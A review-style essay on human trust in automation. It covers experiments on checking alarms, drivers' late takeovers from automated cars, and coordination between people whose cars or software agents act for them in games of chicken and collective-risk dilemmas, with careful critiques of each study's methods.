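In many alarm experiments, people can only obey or ignore an alarm. Outside the laboratory, people can often check an alarm first by looking out of a window or at a camera. Sanchez notes that people seldom ignore true alarms in experiments that let them check. When they doubt an alarm, they check it instead.

Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) that show how much it matters whether people can check an alarm. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were genuine between 10% and 90% of the time. They ignored many of the alarms that were seldom genuine when they couldn't check them, but far fewer when they could, even if checking took more effort. When a second task became more demanding, they went back to ignoring alarms. People may therefore ignore an alarm because they lack time,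 not because they trust it less.

Schuler also combined results from earlier experiments to see how often people followed a system without checking. People obeyed alarms without checking about 7 percentage points more often when the share of genuine alarms was 10 points higher, and they accepted silence without checking about 9 points more often when it was correct 10 points more often. As alarms and silence became less dependable, people checked them more. Misses seemed to increase checking more than false alarms did, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

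In Schuler's experiments, people looked for threats in images with an imperfect aid while doing a tracking task. With practice, they came closer to the strategy that Schuler had calculated would earn the most points. They gave up some accuracy in finding threats to pay more attention to tracking. Leaving an alarm unchecked can therefore be a sensible use of time, even when checking it would have improved the response to that alarm.

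Pilots face a similar conflict between watching for traffic and flying the aircraft. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a joystick task that stood in for flying and a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned them when another aircraft was likely to pass too close, but they could also judge this from the display. In the first experiment, 12 pilots used alerts with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. In the second, another 12 used alerts with four false alarms for every miss.

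With more false alarms, the pilots took up to about a second longer to respond to conflicts, but only when the joystick task was easy. As in the dilemma of waiting, they may have been gathering evidence, checking doubtful alerts when they had attention to spare, although the experiment did not record checks directly. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that waiting also helped pilots judge conflicts more accurately, because the other aircraft's path became clearer.

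An extra "maybe" alert for borderline cases did not help pilots divide their attention. In the first experiment, pilots did worse on the joystick task with the extra alert than with a simple on-off alert. When the joystick task was difficult, they also responded to conflicts more slowly with the extra alert. Information about how certain an alarm is might save pilots some checks, but using that information takes attention.

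### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found that false alarms harmed both performance and trust more than misses did. In the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, for example, people with an aid prone to false alarms did worse at tracking than people with no aid. Sanchez describes an earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people with such an aid also detected fewer system failures than people working alone, even though the aid was meant to help them detect failures.

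Some of the evidence that false alarms do more harm than misses is weaker than it seems. Sanchez cites an experiment by Lehto and colleagues (2000), in which drivers earned less money with an overtaking aid that gave many false alarms than with one that made only a few misses. But the first aid was about 70% reliable and the second about 90%, so overall reliability could explain the difference. In a driving study by Gupta and colleagues (2001), early warnings of skids reduced trust more than late ones did. The early warnings were counted as false alarms and the late ones as misses, although the skids were real in both cases.

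In other experiments, misses did more harm than false alarms. Sanchez's miss group had more collisions than the false-alarm group and did worse at the tracking task. The miss group had more to check, and looking at the right moment was difficult. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, pilots whose alerts gave more false alarms and fewer misses made smaller tracking errors. They also distinguished conflicts from safe passes much better, scoring 3.38 against 1.89 on a scale where 0 is chance. Their alerts were only slightly more accurate, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large improvement. The two experiments also used different pilots, although their experience was similar.

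In that study, pilots with simple on-off alerts relied more on silence when there were more false alarms and fewer misses, as originally predicted. But their response times suggested that they also complied more with the alerts, when they had been expected to comply less. Fewer misses may have improved their opinion of the alerts as a whole. Because the two error rates usually change together, it is hard to attribute a change in behaviour to either one.

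Part of the disagreement may come from how noticeable the errors are. Jackson and colleagues found that false alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* cites a similar finding by Madhavan and colleagues (2006), who compared false alarms and misses that people could easily recognise as errors. These results suggest that false alarms do not always damage trust more than misses do, and that when they do, it may sometimes be only because people notice them more easily.

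The extra work also depends on how often the alarm sounds. Sanchez argues that false alarms should interfere more with other tasks when alarms are frequent, because people have many to check. When alarms are rare, misses should interfere more, because people have to keep watching through long silences.

Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. If an automatic train fails to detect a person on the track, that person could die, while a false alarm might cause only a delay. False alarms are more serious when the machine also manoeuvres, as with nuisance activations in fighter aircraft. Sanchez set the same penalty of one acre for both errors, which made it possible to compare how people responded to them, but the experiment could not show which error a designer should prefer.

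Wickens and Colcombe favour accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, but they warn against taking this too far. About half of the aircraft in their experiments were on a conflicting course, so about 70% of the alerts were genuine even with the version of the warning system that was prone to false alarms. A much larger share of alarms is false when danger is rare, so experiments with frequent danger may underestimate how often people would ignore the same system in everyday use.

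## Driving-simulator and test-track studies of late or missed intervention

Because danger is rare on the road, drivers who meet it may not have had to correct the car for a long time. Experiments on late intervention recreate this situation in a simulator or in a real car on a closed track. The participant lets the car steer and keep its distance, and for about half an hour nothing goes wrong, which gives trust time to build. Then the car meets something it cannot handle, such as a stationary vehicle in its lane. Cameras record where the driver looks and when their hands reach the wheel, and sensors record when they steer or brake.

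In some of these experiments the car alerts drivers to take over, while in others it fails without alerting them, which researchers call a silent failure.

### The stages of an intervention

A driver who avoids the obstacle has to get through four stages, and researchers can observe some of them much better than others.

| Stage | What the driver does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
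| Noticing | Sees the obstacle | Direction of gaze |
| Understanding | Realises that the car will not avoid it | Answers in an interview afterwards |
| Deciding | Chooses to step in instead of waiting | Interview answers, hands or feet moving to the controls |
| Acting | Steers or brakes | Steering angle, pedal position, distance left |

Under the intervention rule, a driver who understands what is happening raises their estimate of the chance that the car is failing, and decides to step in when they judge that chance high enough to justify it. Meanwhile, the chance of rescue falls. Trust could delay any stage. A trusting driver may look away, assume that the car has detected the obstacle, wait to see what it does, or have a foot too far from the brake.

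Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers that the car requests. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. In one earlier analysis they cite, average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that simulators and real cars can give quite different results, although the drivers and situations may have differed too.

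Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers need, which may be several times as long as the rest. If a car gives everyone the average time, many drivers will have too little. But a very early request to take over can look like a false alarm, and some drivers may ignore it.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

A common explanation for late intervention is that drivers who trust the car stop watching the road. The UK government's evidence review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, links misplaced trust to reduced attention and responsiveness. Making drivers watch the road would solve the problem only if inattention were the sole cause.

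Researchers at Volvo Cars ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 of the company's employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each participant sat in a car that drove itself behind a robot-controlled lead car, mostly at 70 km/h. After about 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The participant then had about three seconds before reaching the object. It had also been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

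In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could manage the whole drive but that they should supervise it. They received no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. This car braked by itself, so nobody crashed. Only one driver began steering before it braked.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake for the object. The researchers also did much more to keep drivers engaged.

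| Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 16, second experiment | Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30, third experiment | Training on the car's limits, reminders to watch the road | 7 (23%) |
| 30, third experiment | Same training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 (30%) |

The reminders made drivers watch the road much more, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object. The five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. In the group reminded to hold the wheel, seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on it during the last 15 seconds.

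Some of these drivers probably failed to notice the object, even though they were looking towards it. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had not seen the bag before the lead car swerved. Others saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to step in. With three seconds available, waiting even one second for the car to react could make a collision unavoidable.

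Attention therefore wasn't enough to prevent every crash, but it still mattered. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the object. Gaze-tracking cameras and steering-wheel sensors can reduce this kind of inattention, but they cannot detect whether the driver knows that the car will not brake.

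The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash. The difference is large, but the researchers asked the question after the drive, and a driver who had just done nothing might report high trust to explain their inaction. Several drivers did say in interviews that they had relied on the car to stop or steer, which supports a role for trust.

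Experiencing an earlier fault did not prevent the crashes either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. They may have seen little connection between the car drifting out of its lane and the car failing to detect an object.

The experiments had no group that drove manually, so they cannot show how many of the crashes automation caused. The groups were also too small to show whether the training helped. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate in these conditions could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. Even the lower figure would be a serious problem for a car that depends on its driver as a backup.

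### Trust in cruise control and the timing of braking

A Japanese simulator study measured trust while people were driving instead of afterwards. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019) had 13 people drive with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. Drivers reported their trust continuously with two paddles on the steering wheel. They touched neither paddle if they trusted the system completely, held one if they trusted it moderately, and held both if they distrusted it.

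Equipment problems left usable data from ten people. They drove for about an hour in total, and the cruise control handled a series of vehicles cutting in. Then a large trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle that the system could not detect well. Five of the ten drivers hit the stopped vehicle.

Liu and colleagues added up each driver's trust over the dangerous event, scoring each moment as 2 for complete trust, 1 for moderate trust and 0 for distrust. Drivers with higher totals braked later, with a correlation of 0.75. This analysis covers only nine drivers because driver 13 had no braking time, having never braked before colliding. A separate comparison that included driver 13 found more trust among the drivers who collided.

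Leaving out driver 13 is understandable, but it removes the clearest case of a missed intervention. A better analysis would include the driver and treat their braking time as unknown but later than the collision. This would probably strengthen the correlation if the driver's trust was high during the event, and weaken it if it was low. With only nine people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

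Differences in how quickly drivers noticed the stopped vehicle could also explain the result. A driver who notices it late will keep reporting complete trust for longer and will also brake later. Measuring trust just before the trailer swerved would better test whether trust delays braking.

Trust might also affect the later stages of an intervention. Drivers who mostly trusted the system sometimes moved their feet well away from the pedals, which they rarely did when they distrusted it. Two cautious drivers instead kept a foot near the brake, perhaps to make up for being less ready mentally. Another driver with high trust braked later than the others who avoided the collision, but so hard that the car stopped less than half a metre from the obstacle.

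### Cautious and permissive automatic braking

The kinds of mistakes a car makes before an emergency may affect how closely people watch it. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested this with 48 people in a simulated suburb. Their car's automatic emergency braking either missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked when there was no danger. Everyone then experienced a potentially fatal failure.

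Drivers whose braking system was less sensitive were more vigilant and handled the failure better. This fits the laboratory finding that people check more while an alarm is silent if it has missed events before. Drivers also did worse when the car was more automated, whether its braking system erred by missing hazards or by braking unnecessarily.

A system that misses more dangers is safer overall only if it makes drivers vigilant enough to offset the extra misses. Suppose that, in 1,000 dangerous situations, a permissive system misses 50 and a cautious one misses 10. If drivers prevent 90% of the collisions that the permissive system would cause and 40% of those that the cautious one would, there will be five collisions with the permissive system and six with the cautious one. If drivers using the permissive system prevent only 80%, there will be ten collisions with it. Designers would therefore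 need to know how much vigilance changes, as well as the direction of the change.

### Reliability, wording and type of error

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, asked 30 people to ride in a simulated car through fog while playing a word game. Near a junction, the car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight. Participants had seven seconds to choose by pressing a key. The suggestions were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Each person completed 16 drives, some with a pedestrian by the road and others with an empty junction.

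| Correct suggestions | Suggestions followed | Trust, out of 5 | Self-rated awareness of the situation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| 75% | 76% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 3.09 | 3.26 |

People trusted the more reliable car more but reported less awareness of the situation. One participant, whose car never failed, said she had virtually stopped looking at the road by the last few drives. Such inattention could later cause a driver to miss a needed intervention.

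Li and colleagues regard following the suggestions as one of the best behavioural signs of trust. But participants made the correct choice in 98% of drives, so someone who ignored the suggestions and looked only at the junction would have "followed" the three systems at almost exactly the same rates. These rates therefore measure how often the car was right, and give little evidence about whether trust affected people's choices.

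Before each drive, participants read a description of the car's reliability in either positive terms, such as a high chance of success, or negative terms, such as a low chance of failure. The wording had no significant effect on trust or behaviour. The introductions in Körber, Baseler and Bengler's experiment did change drivers' behaviour, but they gave the two groups different information. Rewording the same fact may matter much less than telling drivers about a limitation they did not know about.

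The type of error somewhat affected people's decisions. With the 50% system, they chose wrongly at about 10% of empty junctions, where the mistake was to brake for nothing, but at only about 1% of junctions with a pedestrian. Confirming that nobody was there may have been harder than spotting someone the car had missed.

Trust was slightly higher in drives that could involve a false alarm (3.57) than in those that could involve a miss (3.46). Li and colleagues report this difference as significant, but they give the same test statistic for the effect of wording, which they report as not significant. The analysis also treats 480 drives by 30 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

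These choices differ from real takeovers. Participants never touched the steering wheel or pedals. Before each drive, the experimenters also told them they were using a different car from a different supplier, which made the drives easier to compare but gave participants little reason to carry trust from one to the next.

### Silent failures with and without warnings

A warning can help a driver notice a problem and understand that they have to act. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles measured the effect of a warning when a car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. They recruited 72 people and analysed the trust ratings of 50 after removing invalid sessions. Each person completed four drives, with and without a warning, in light and heavy traffic. When the car was less than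 five seconds from a collision, the warning told the driver to brake.

UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports that drivers had a 6% probability of a collision with warnings and up to 52% without them. The conditions favoured the warning, because participants had practised stopping the car in response to the same message during training.

Trust was also higher after drives with a warning, averaging 4.66 out of 7, than after drives without one, where it averaged 3.90. Correa-Jullian and colleagues conclude that silent failures are particularly damaging to trust. But drivers gave these ratings after each drive, when many of those who got no warning had just crashed. The crash may have lowered their trust more than the lack of a warning did.

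*Under pressure*, another simulator study, found the opposite pattern. An obvious failure, in which ransomware took over the car's screen, reduced trust more than a silent one, a lack of turn signals that a driver busy with something else could easily miss. How much a failure reduces trust may therefore depend mostly on whether people notice it and what happens next.

Warnings do not always prevent collisions either. In a US Federal Highway Administration experiment, the car ahead braked as hard as it could. A warning sound combined with automatic braking reduced collisions, but neither did so alone. In such a sudden emergency, a driver may understand the warning at once and still have too little time to stop.

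*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studied displays meant to help drivers anticipate trouble during silent failures. Its statistical models suggest that the displays affected takeovers partly by improving drivers' awareness of the situation. This fits the Volvo results, in which many drivers were looking at the road but did not realise in time what they had to do.

### Needless takeovers and failures to override

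Most of these experiments count only interventions that come too late, but a few also show people stepping in when the car would have coped. In a simulator experiment at Stanford University, 42 people supervised a car through a series of situations. At the end, another vehicle cut in sharply, but the automation could avoid it and a collision with that vehicle was impossible. Thirty drivers took evasive action anyway, including 15 of the 17 who said afterwards that they had expected the car to handle it.

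These unnecessary interventions may still have been reasonable under the intervention rule, because the drivers couldn't know that a collision was impossible. The drivers may also have reacted before they had time to consider how much they trusted the car.

In *Do you trust me?*, drivers spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, though an experimenter in the back seat was steering. When a hazard later appeared suddenly, most of them let the car swerve around it. The paper treats their inaction as a sign of trust, but the researchers did not ask them about trust, and some may have been too surprised to react.

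Higher stakes seem to make people take over more often. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 drivers who could watch YouTube while the car drove. One drive had heavy rain, the car swerved slightly within its lane, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. They trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over more often than in an earlier drive in good weather. Some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, because the swerves were not dangerous in themselves. But the swerves were evidence that the car was less reliable, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of risk.

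In a later drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the swerving began and less as soon as it stopped, but their trust recovered more gradually.

Drivers can also fail to override a car that brakes for no reason. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports that 25 of 32 drivers could not cancel such braking by pressing the accelerator, although half the group had read information similar to that in the car's manual. In another test, the steering assistance reached its limit in a bend, and none of the 32 stayed in their lane. Returning their hands to the wheel added to their reaction time. These failures may have more to do with knowing and reaching the controls than with trusting the car too much.

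### How far the results apply

A surprise failure can be used only once per driver, because afterward drivers know that the car can fail and that the experimenters are studying their response. Each driver therefore provides one result, which may reflect a momentary lapse or a lasting habit, and researchers need large groups to estimate how common crashes are.

Repeating the failure gives more data but changes what the experiment measures. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that drivers may become practised at responding to a few specific failures. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, told 24 drivers that the automation might cause collisions and then had it steer towards a motorcycle in all eight automated drives. This design is of little use for studying how people react to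 a first failure, but useful for studying how they take back control. For example, drivers felt less in control when the steering wheel resisted them.

The test setting could affect the results in either direction. Some drivers who hit the rubbish bag said that doing so probably wasn't dangerous in a controlled test. They might have acted sooner on a public road. But people in an experiment also know that someone is watching them, so they may pay more attention than they would on their way to work.

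A half-hour session is also too short to show effects that may develop over months of ownership. Owners may learn which situations their car handles badly, or they may grow used to not having to intervene.

The standard design also makes it hard to judge whether people delegate too much overall. Every drive ends with a failure, so a driver who takes over at the slightest doubt gets a perfect score. To measure both too much and too little delegation, an experiment also needs comparable situations in which the car would do better than the driver, and a penalty for taking over in them.

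## Experiments in which two people's machines must avoid each other

Another driver reacts to an approaching car, unlike a rubbish bag on a test track. Suppose the survey boat meets a second survey boat, with its own operator, in a narrow channel. The first boat can hold its course if the second turns away, but has to turn if the second does not. Both success rates in the delegation rule therefore depend on what the other operator and boat do. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* makes the same point about merging and junctions, where the way vehicles influence and respond to each other determines both safety and who goes first.

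Two machines that each plan sensibly can still fail together if they don't agree on which will give way. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to move into a lane where another car was driving alongside. When both cars planned for the merging car to go ahead, they finished in 6.25 seconds on average, and when both planned for it to go behind, they took 4.87 seconds. When each car assumed that it had priority, they almost always failed to finish safely. When each tried to let the other go first, neither finished within the 10-second limit. These failures occurred even though the cars had perfect information about each other's position and speed.

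### The game of chicken

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied this problem with a driving version of the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road, and each can go straight or swerve. Let *b* be the benefit of driving the whole road without obstruction, and *c* the cost of swerving by hand, which includes lost time and effort. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, one driver's payoffs are:

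| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| This driver goes straight | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| This driver swerves | 7 | 7 |

A driver should do the opposite of what they expect the other driver to do. If the other driver swerves with probability *r*, going straight earns 10*r* on average, while swerving always earns 7. Going straight is therefore better only when *r* is above 0.7.

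Drivers who meet repeatedly can take turns giving way. Each then gets 10 in one round and 7 in the next, an average of 8.5, or *b* − *c*/2, compared with 7 if both swerve every time. But one of them has to give way first, without knowing whether the other will do so in the next round.

### Robot cars on a single-lane road

Shirado and colleagues recruited 300 people online and put them in 150 pairs. Each person drove a small, real robot car over the internet, using the view from its onboard camera. The cars faced each other on one road, and each had to reach the opposite end. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds together. In each round, a player's bonus started at $1.50 and fell steadily to zero over 30 seconds, and players got no bonus if they crashed.

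The main experiment used 240 of these people, with 15 pairs in each of eight conditions. There were four kinds of car:

- Manual cars only warned the player about an obstacle ahead.
- Cars with automatic braking also stopped once at a fixed distance, but the player still had to steer around the obstacle.
- Cars with automatic steering swerved off the road at the last moment if the player had not done so.
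- Cars with both systems stopped once and then, if they kept approaching, slowed by 75% and swerved.

In half the pairs, the players could also send each other two fixed messages ("Go ahead." and "Thank you!"). Both players in a pair had the same equipment and knew it.

| Car | Rounds in which one player gave way, no messages | Rounds in which players took turns, no messages | Rounds in which players took turns, with messages |
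|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | Similar to automatic braking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, pairs in manual cars crashed in 10.7% of rounds. Automatic steering significantly reduced crashes but did not eliminate them, because a player returning to the road could still hit the other car from the side. Automatic braking did not significantly change the crash rate, and pairs with both systems behaved much like pairs with braking alone.

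Players with automatic steering could still swerve by hand, but they left the manoeuvre to the car on 88% of occasions without messages and 71% with them.

Taking turns depended on timing. A driver who swerved early and slowly gave the other time to notice and go straight, and messages made the other more likely to swerve in the next round. Automatic braking slowed the cars, which gave players more time to react and communicate. Automatic steering left them less time, because they drove faster and often passed each other before they could respond to a swerve or read a message. Players sent a message 15% of the time with automatic steering, compared with 42% in manual cars.

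Shirado and colleagues also report that automatic steering made people more self-centred. They scored each manoeuvre by how much it helped the player and the partner, and classed 79% of manoeuvres with automatic steering as purely self-interested, against 14% in manual cars. But their scoring gave players no credit for helping the partner when the car swerved. The share of self-interested manoeuvres (88.0% without messages and 70.7% with them) almost matches the share of swerves that players left to the car (88.3% and 71.0%). The score therefore mostly measures how often players left the swerving to the car, and is weak evidence of how much they cared about each other.

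### How automatic steering changes the game

With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight no longer crash. Each receives *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is the loss from the delay when the car swerves by itself. The result depends on the size of *c*\*.

| *c*\* | Both go straight | Both swerve by hand | Take turns (average) | Best move in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8.5 | Straight, whatever the other does |
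| 2 | 8 | 7 | 8.5 | Straight, whatever the other does |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 8.5 | Straight is never worse |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 8.5 | Depends on the other driver |

Shirado and colleagues say that automatic steering turns chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma when *c*\* is no more than *c*, but their payoffs do not fit the definition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each person does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Here, going straight counts as defecting and swerving as cooperating. Going straight does pay more whatever the other driver does, except that when *c*\* equals *c*, the two moves tie against a driver who goes straight. But both going straight pays at least as much as both swerving, so the drivers would not do better if both cooperated. With *c*\* = 2, for example, both going straight pays 8 and both swerving pays 7.

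Drivers who rely on the steering can lose the benefit of taking turns. Taking turns averages *b* − *c*/2 per round, which is more than *b* − *c*\* only if *c*\* is greater than *c*/2, or 1.5 in this example. Compared with drivers who take turns, those who rely on the steering lose half a point per round if *c*\* is 2 and gain half a point if *c*\* is 1.

Players with automatic steering earned more than players in any other condition, including those who successfully took turns. Among pairs with messages, they earned $0.654 per round, compared with $0.558 in manual cars. An automatic swerve therefore probably cost less than half as much as a manual one, although faster driving may also have raised earnings. If only money mattered, both players were usually right to leave the swerve to the car. Those who swerved by hand delegated too little, unless they also valued courtesy.

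Some players probably valued the chance to take turns. They were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, regardless of how much they earned. Shirado and colleagues go further and describe the 14.7% that players in manual cars gave up as a surcharge for that chance. But the difference does not show what players would have paid for it, because they did not choose their cars and those in manual cars also lost money through crashes.

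The condition with both systems tested whether payoffs alone explain the loss of turn-taking. An automatic swerve reduced players' earnings more than a manual one, so taking turns would have earned them the most. Even with messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once the machine prevents crashes, people stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem.

Payoffs may still be part of the reason. If *c*\* is 5, going straight has an expected payoff of 10*r* + 5(1 − *r*), which is better than swerving when *r* is above 0.4, compared with 0.7 in a manual car. A driver with both systems can therefore reasonably go straight with much less confidence that the other driver will give way, and has less reason to start taking turns.

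### Turning the steering assistance on and off

The other 60 participants could all send messages, and their automatic steering changed after the fifth round. In the 15 pairs where it came on, players immediately gave way less, swerved later, drove faster and sent fewer messages.

In the other 15 pairs, the steering switched off after five rounds, so going straight, which had been safe, could now end in a crash. Players knew the steering was off, but they did not give way significantly more often than the researchers would have expected if it had stayed on. Their speed and use of messages did not change significantly either.

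Shirado and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect on social norms. Bainbridge made a similar point about manual skill fading, but here people may have failed to develop a habit of coordinating with each other. However, 15 pairs and five rounds are limited evidence. Taking turns needs at least two rounds to appear, and the players had not driven manually with their partner before. With more rounds, they might have learned to give way.

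*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, compared real robot cars with virtual ones in 120 pairs of players. Nobody took turns when steering was automatic, in either setting, with or without messages. When steering manually, players took turns in 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds, depending on the setting and whether they could send messages. The results for real cars are so close to those from 2023 that the two sets of data may overlap, which makes the virtual cars the clearer new evidence.

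### Agents that play a group game

Delegation does not always reduce cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation, and that its effect depends partly on how the interaction is structured. Delegation had a different effect in the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must save enough money together to avoid a likely loss.

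In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played this game. Each player started with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. If each player gave 20 over the ten rounds, each kept 20, while if nobody gave anything, each would keep 4 on average.

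Some participants chose one of five software agents to play for them. Three of these each gave the same amount every round. The fourth gave only when the rest of the group had given little in the previous round, and the fifth gave only when the rest had given enough. Other participants set the rules of an agent themselves.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 (67%) |
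| Agents that people chose | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Agents that people customised | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Delegation seems to have helped groups succeed, but the evidence is weak. Even with both kinds of agent-only group combined, chance alone would produce a difference this large between them and the human groups about one time in five. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment. Players' earnings were more unequal when agents were involved.

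A larger experiment found that delegation can increase contributions without making groups more successful. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested 460 people in groups of four. A group that missed its contribution target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. People either played by hand or programmed an agent with a first move, rules for responding to the others' previous contributions, and a total at which it would switch to a second set of rules. After one game, they played a second, which they had not expected, with the same group, and could reprogram their agents.

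When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups playing by hand. They averaged 92 in the first game and 80 in the second, but their totals varied so widely that they were no more likely to reach the target. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, delegation did not significantly change contributions, but 91% of groups playing by hand reached the target, compared with about half of the groups with agents.

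This loss of precision reduced players' earnings. If a group reaches exactly 80 with equal contributions, each player has 20 left. At 79, each has slightly more left but a 50% chance of losing it, so the expected amount falls to about 10. At 92, everyone is safe, but each player has contributed 3 more than necessary.

The two experiments differ in group size, the chance of loss and the kinds of agent available, so their results do not directly contradict each other. With a 50% risk of loss, players keep 20 on average whether everyone contributes half their money or nobody contributes anything. Giving up on the target is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but a group that tries and narrowly misses wastes most of what it gave.

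### Committing in advance and stepping in later

The participants who used agents could not correct them during a game. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the six-person study, suggests that this helped by making people think ahead. It also stopped people who felt betrayed, or tempted to let others pay, from giving less partway through a game.

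The benefit may come from deciding in advance, whether or not a machine carries out the decision. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they interacted directly. People who stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation behaved just as fairly as those who programmed an agent.

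Behaviour between the two games in the four-person experiment fits this explanation. After a failure, people with agents contributed more, while groups that played by hand and failed tended to contribute less than those that succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that planning in advance puts people in a "cold" state of mind, and reacting round by round in a "hot" one. But people with agents could also see how the others had programmed theirs, which may have made a low contribution look more like a mistake than selfishness.

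Someone who can intervene can use information that arrives late, as in the intervention rule, but can also use it to retaliate. For example, if a group of four has saved 76 before the last round and the target is 80, people playing by hand can each add 1 and reach it exactly. Agents that respond to the previous round may add nothing or far too much.

In chicken, commitment can benefit one driver at the other's expense. A driver who could prove that their car was unable to swerve would leave the other to choose between swerving for 7 and crashing. If both did this, they would crash. Automatic steering is a much weaker commitment, because the driver can still swerve by hand before the car does. Taking over also carries a risk, because both operators may do it at the same moment and then both give way or both press on, like the cars in Geary and colleagues' simulation.

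### Trust in the machine and trust in the other person

None of these experiments directly measured people's trust in the machine. In the 2023 driving experiment, players rated their satisfaction with their own driving, their partner's driving and their car. In the follow-up, one player wrote of the steering, "I trusted that it would choose the optimal time to steer right." This comment shows that trust can accompany delegation, but not that players with more trust delegated more. Going straight was also the better choice financially, so even someone with moderate trust in the steering had good reason to use it.

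Fernández Domingos and colleagues assessed trust by asking people whether they would use an agent again, which measures willingness to delegate rather than trust. Most preferred to play for themselves, although more of those who had customised an agent were willing to delegate again. In the mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the agents, when the agents had given slightly more. This shows that people can underrate a machine's contribution, but the result comes from only 15 people, and the agents were playing alongside them, not for them.

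People also had little reason to change how much they trusted the machines, because the automatic steering reliably prevented head-on crashes and the agents followed the rules that people had chosen or written. The experiments therefore did not test whether people would notice a failing machine and intervene in time. Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might rely less on steering that made errors.

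When two people's machines meet, researchers also have to separate several kinds of trust. A driver may swerve early because they doubt their own car's steering, the other car's steering or the other driver's willingness to give way, and the manoeuvre is the same in each case.

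## Aircraft collision avoidance in service: radar records, pilot reports and simulators

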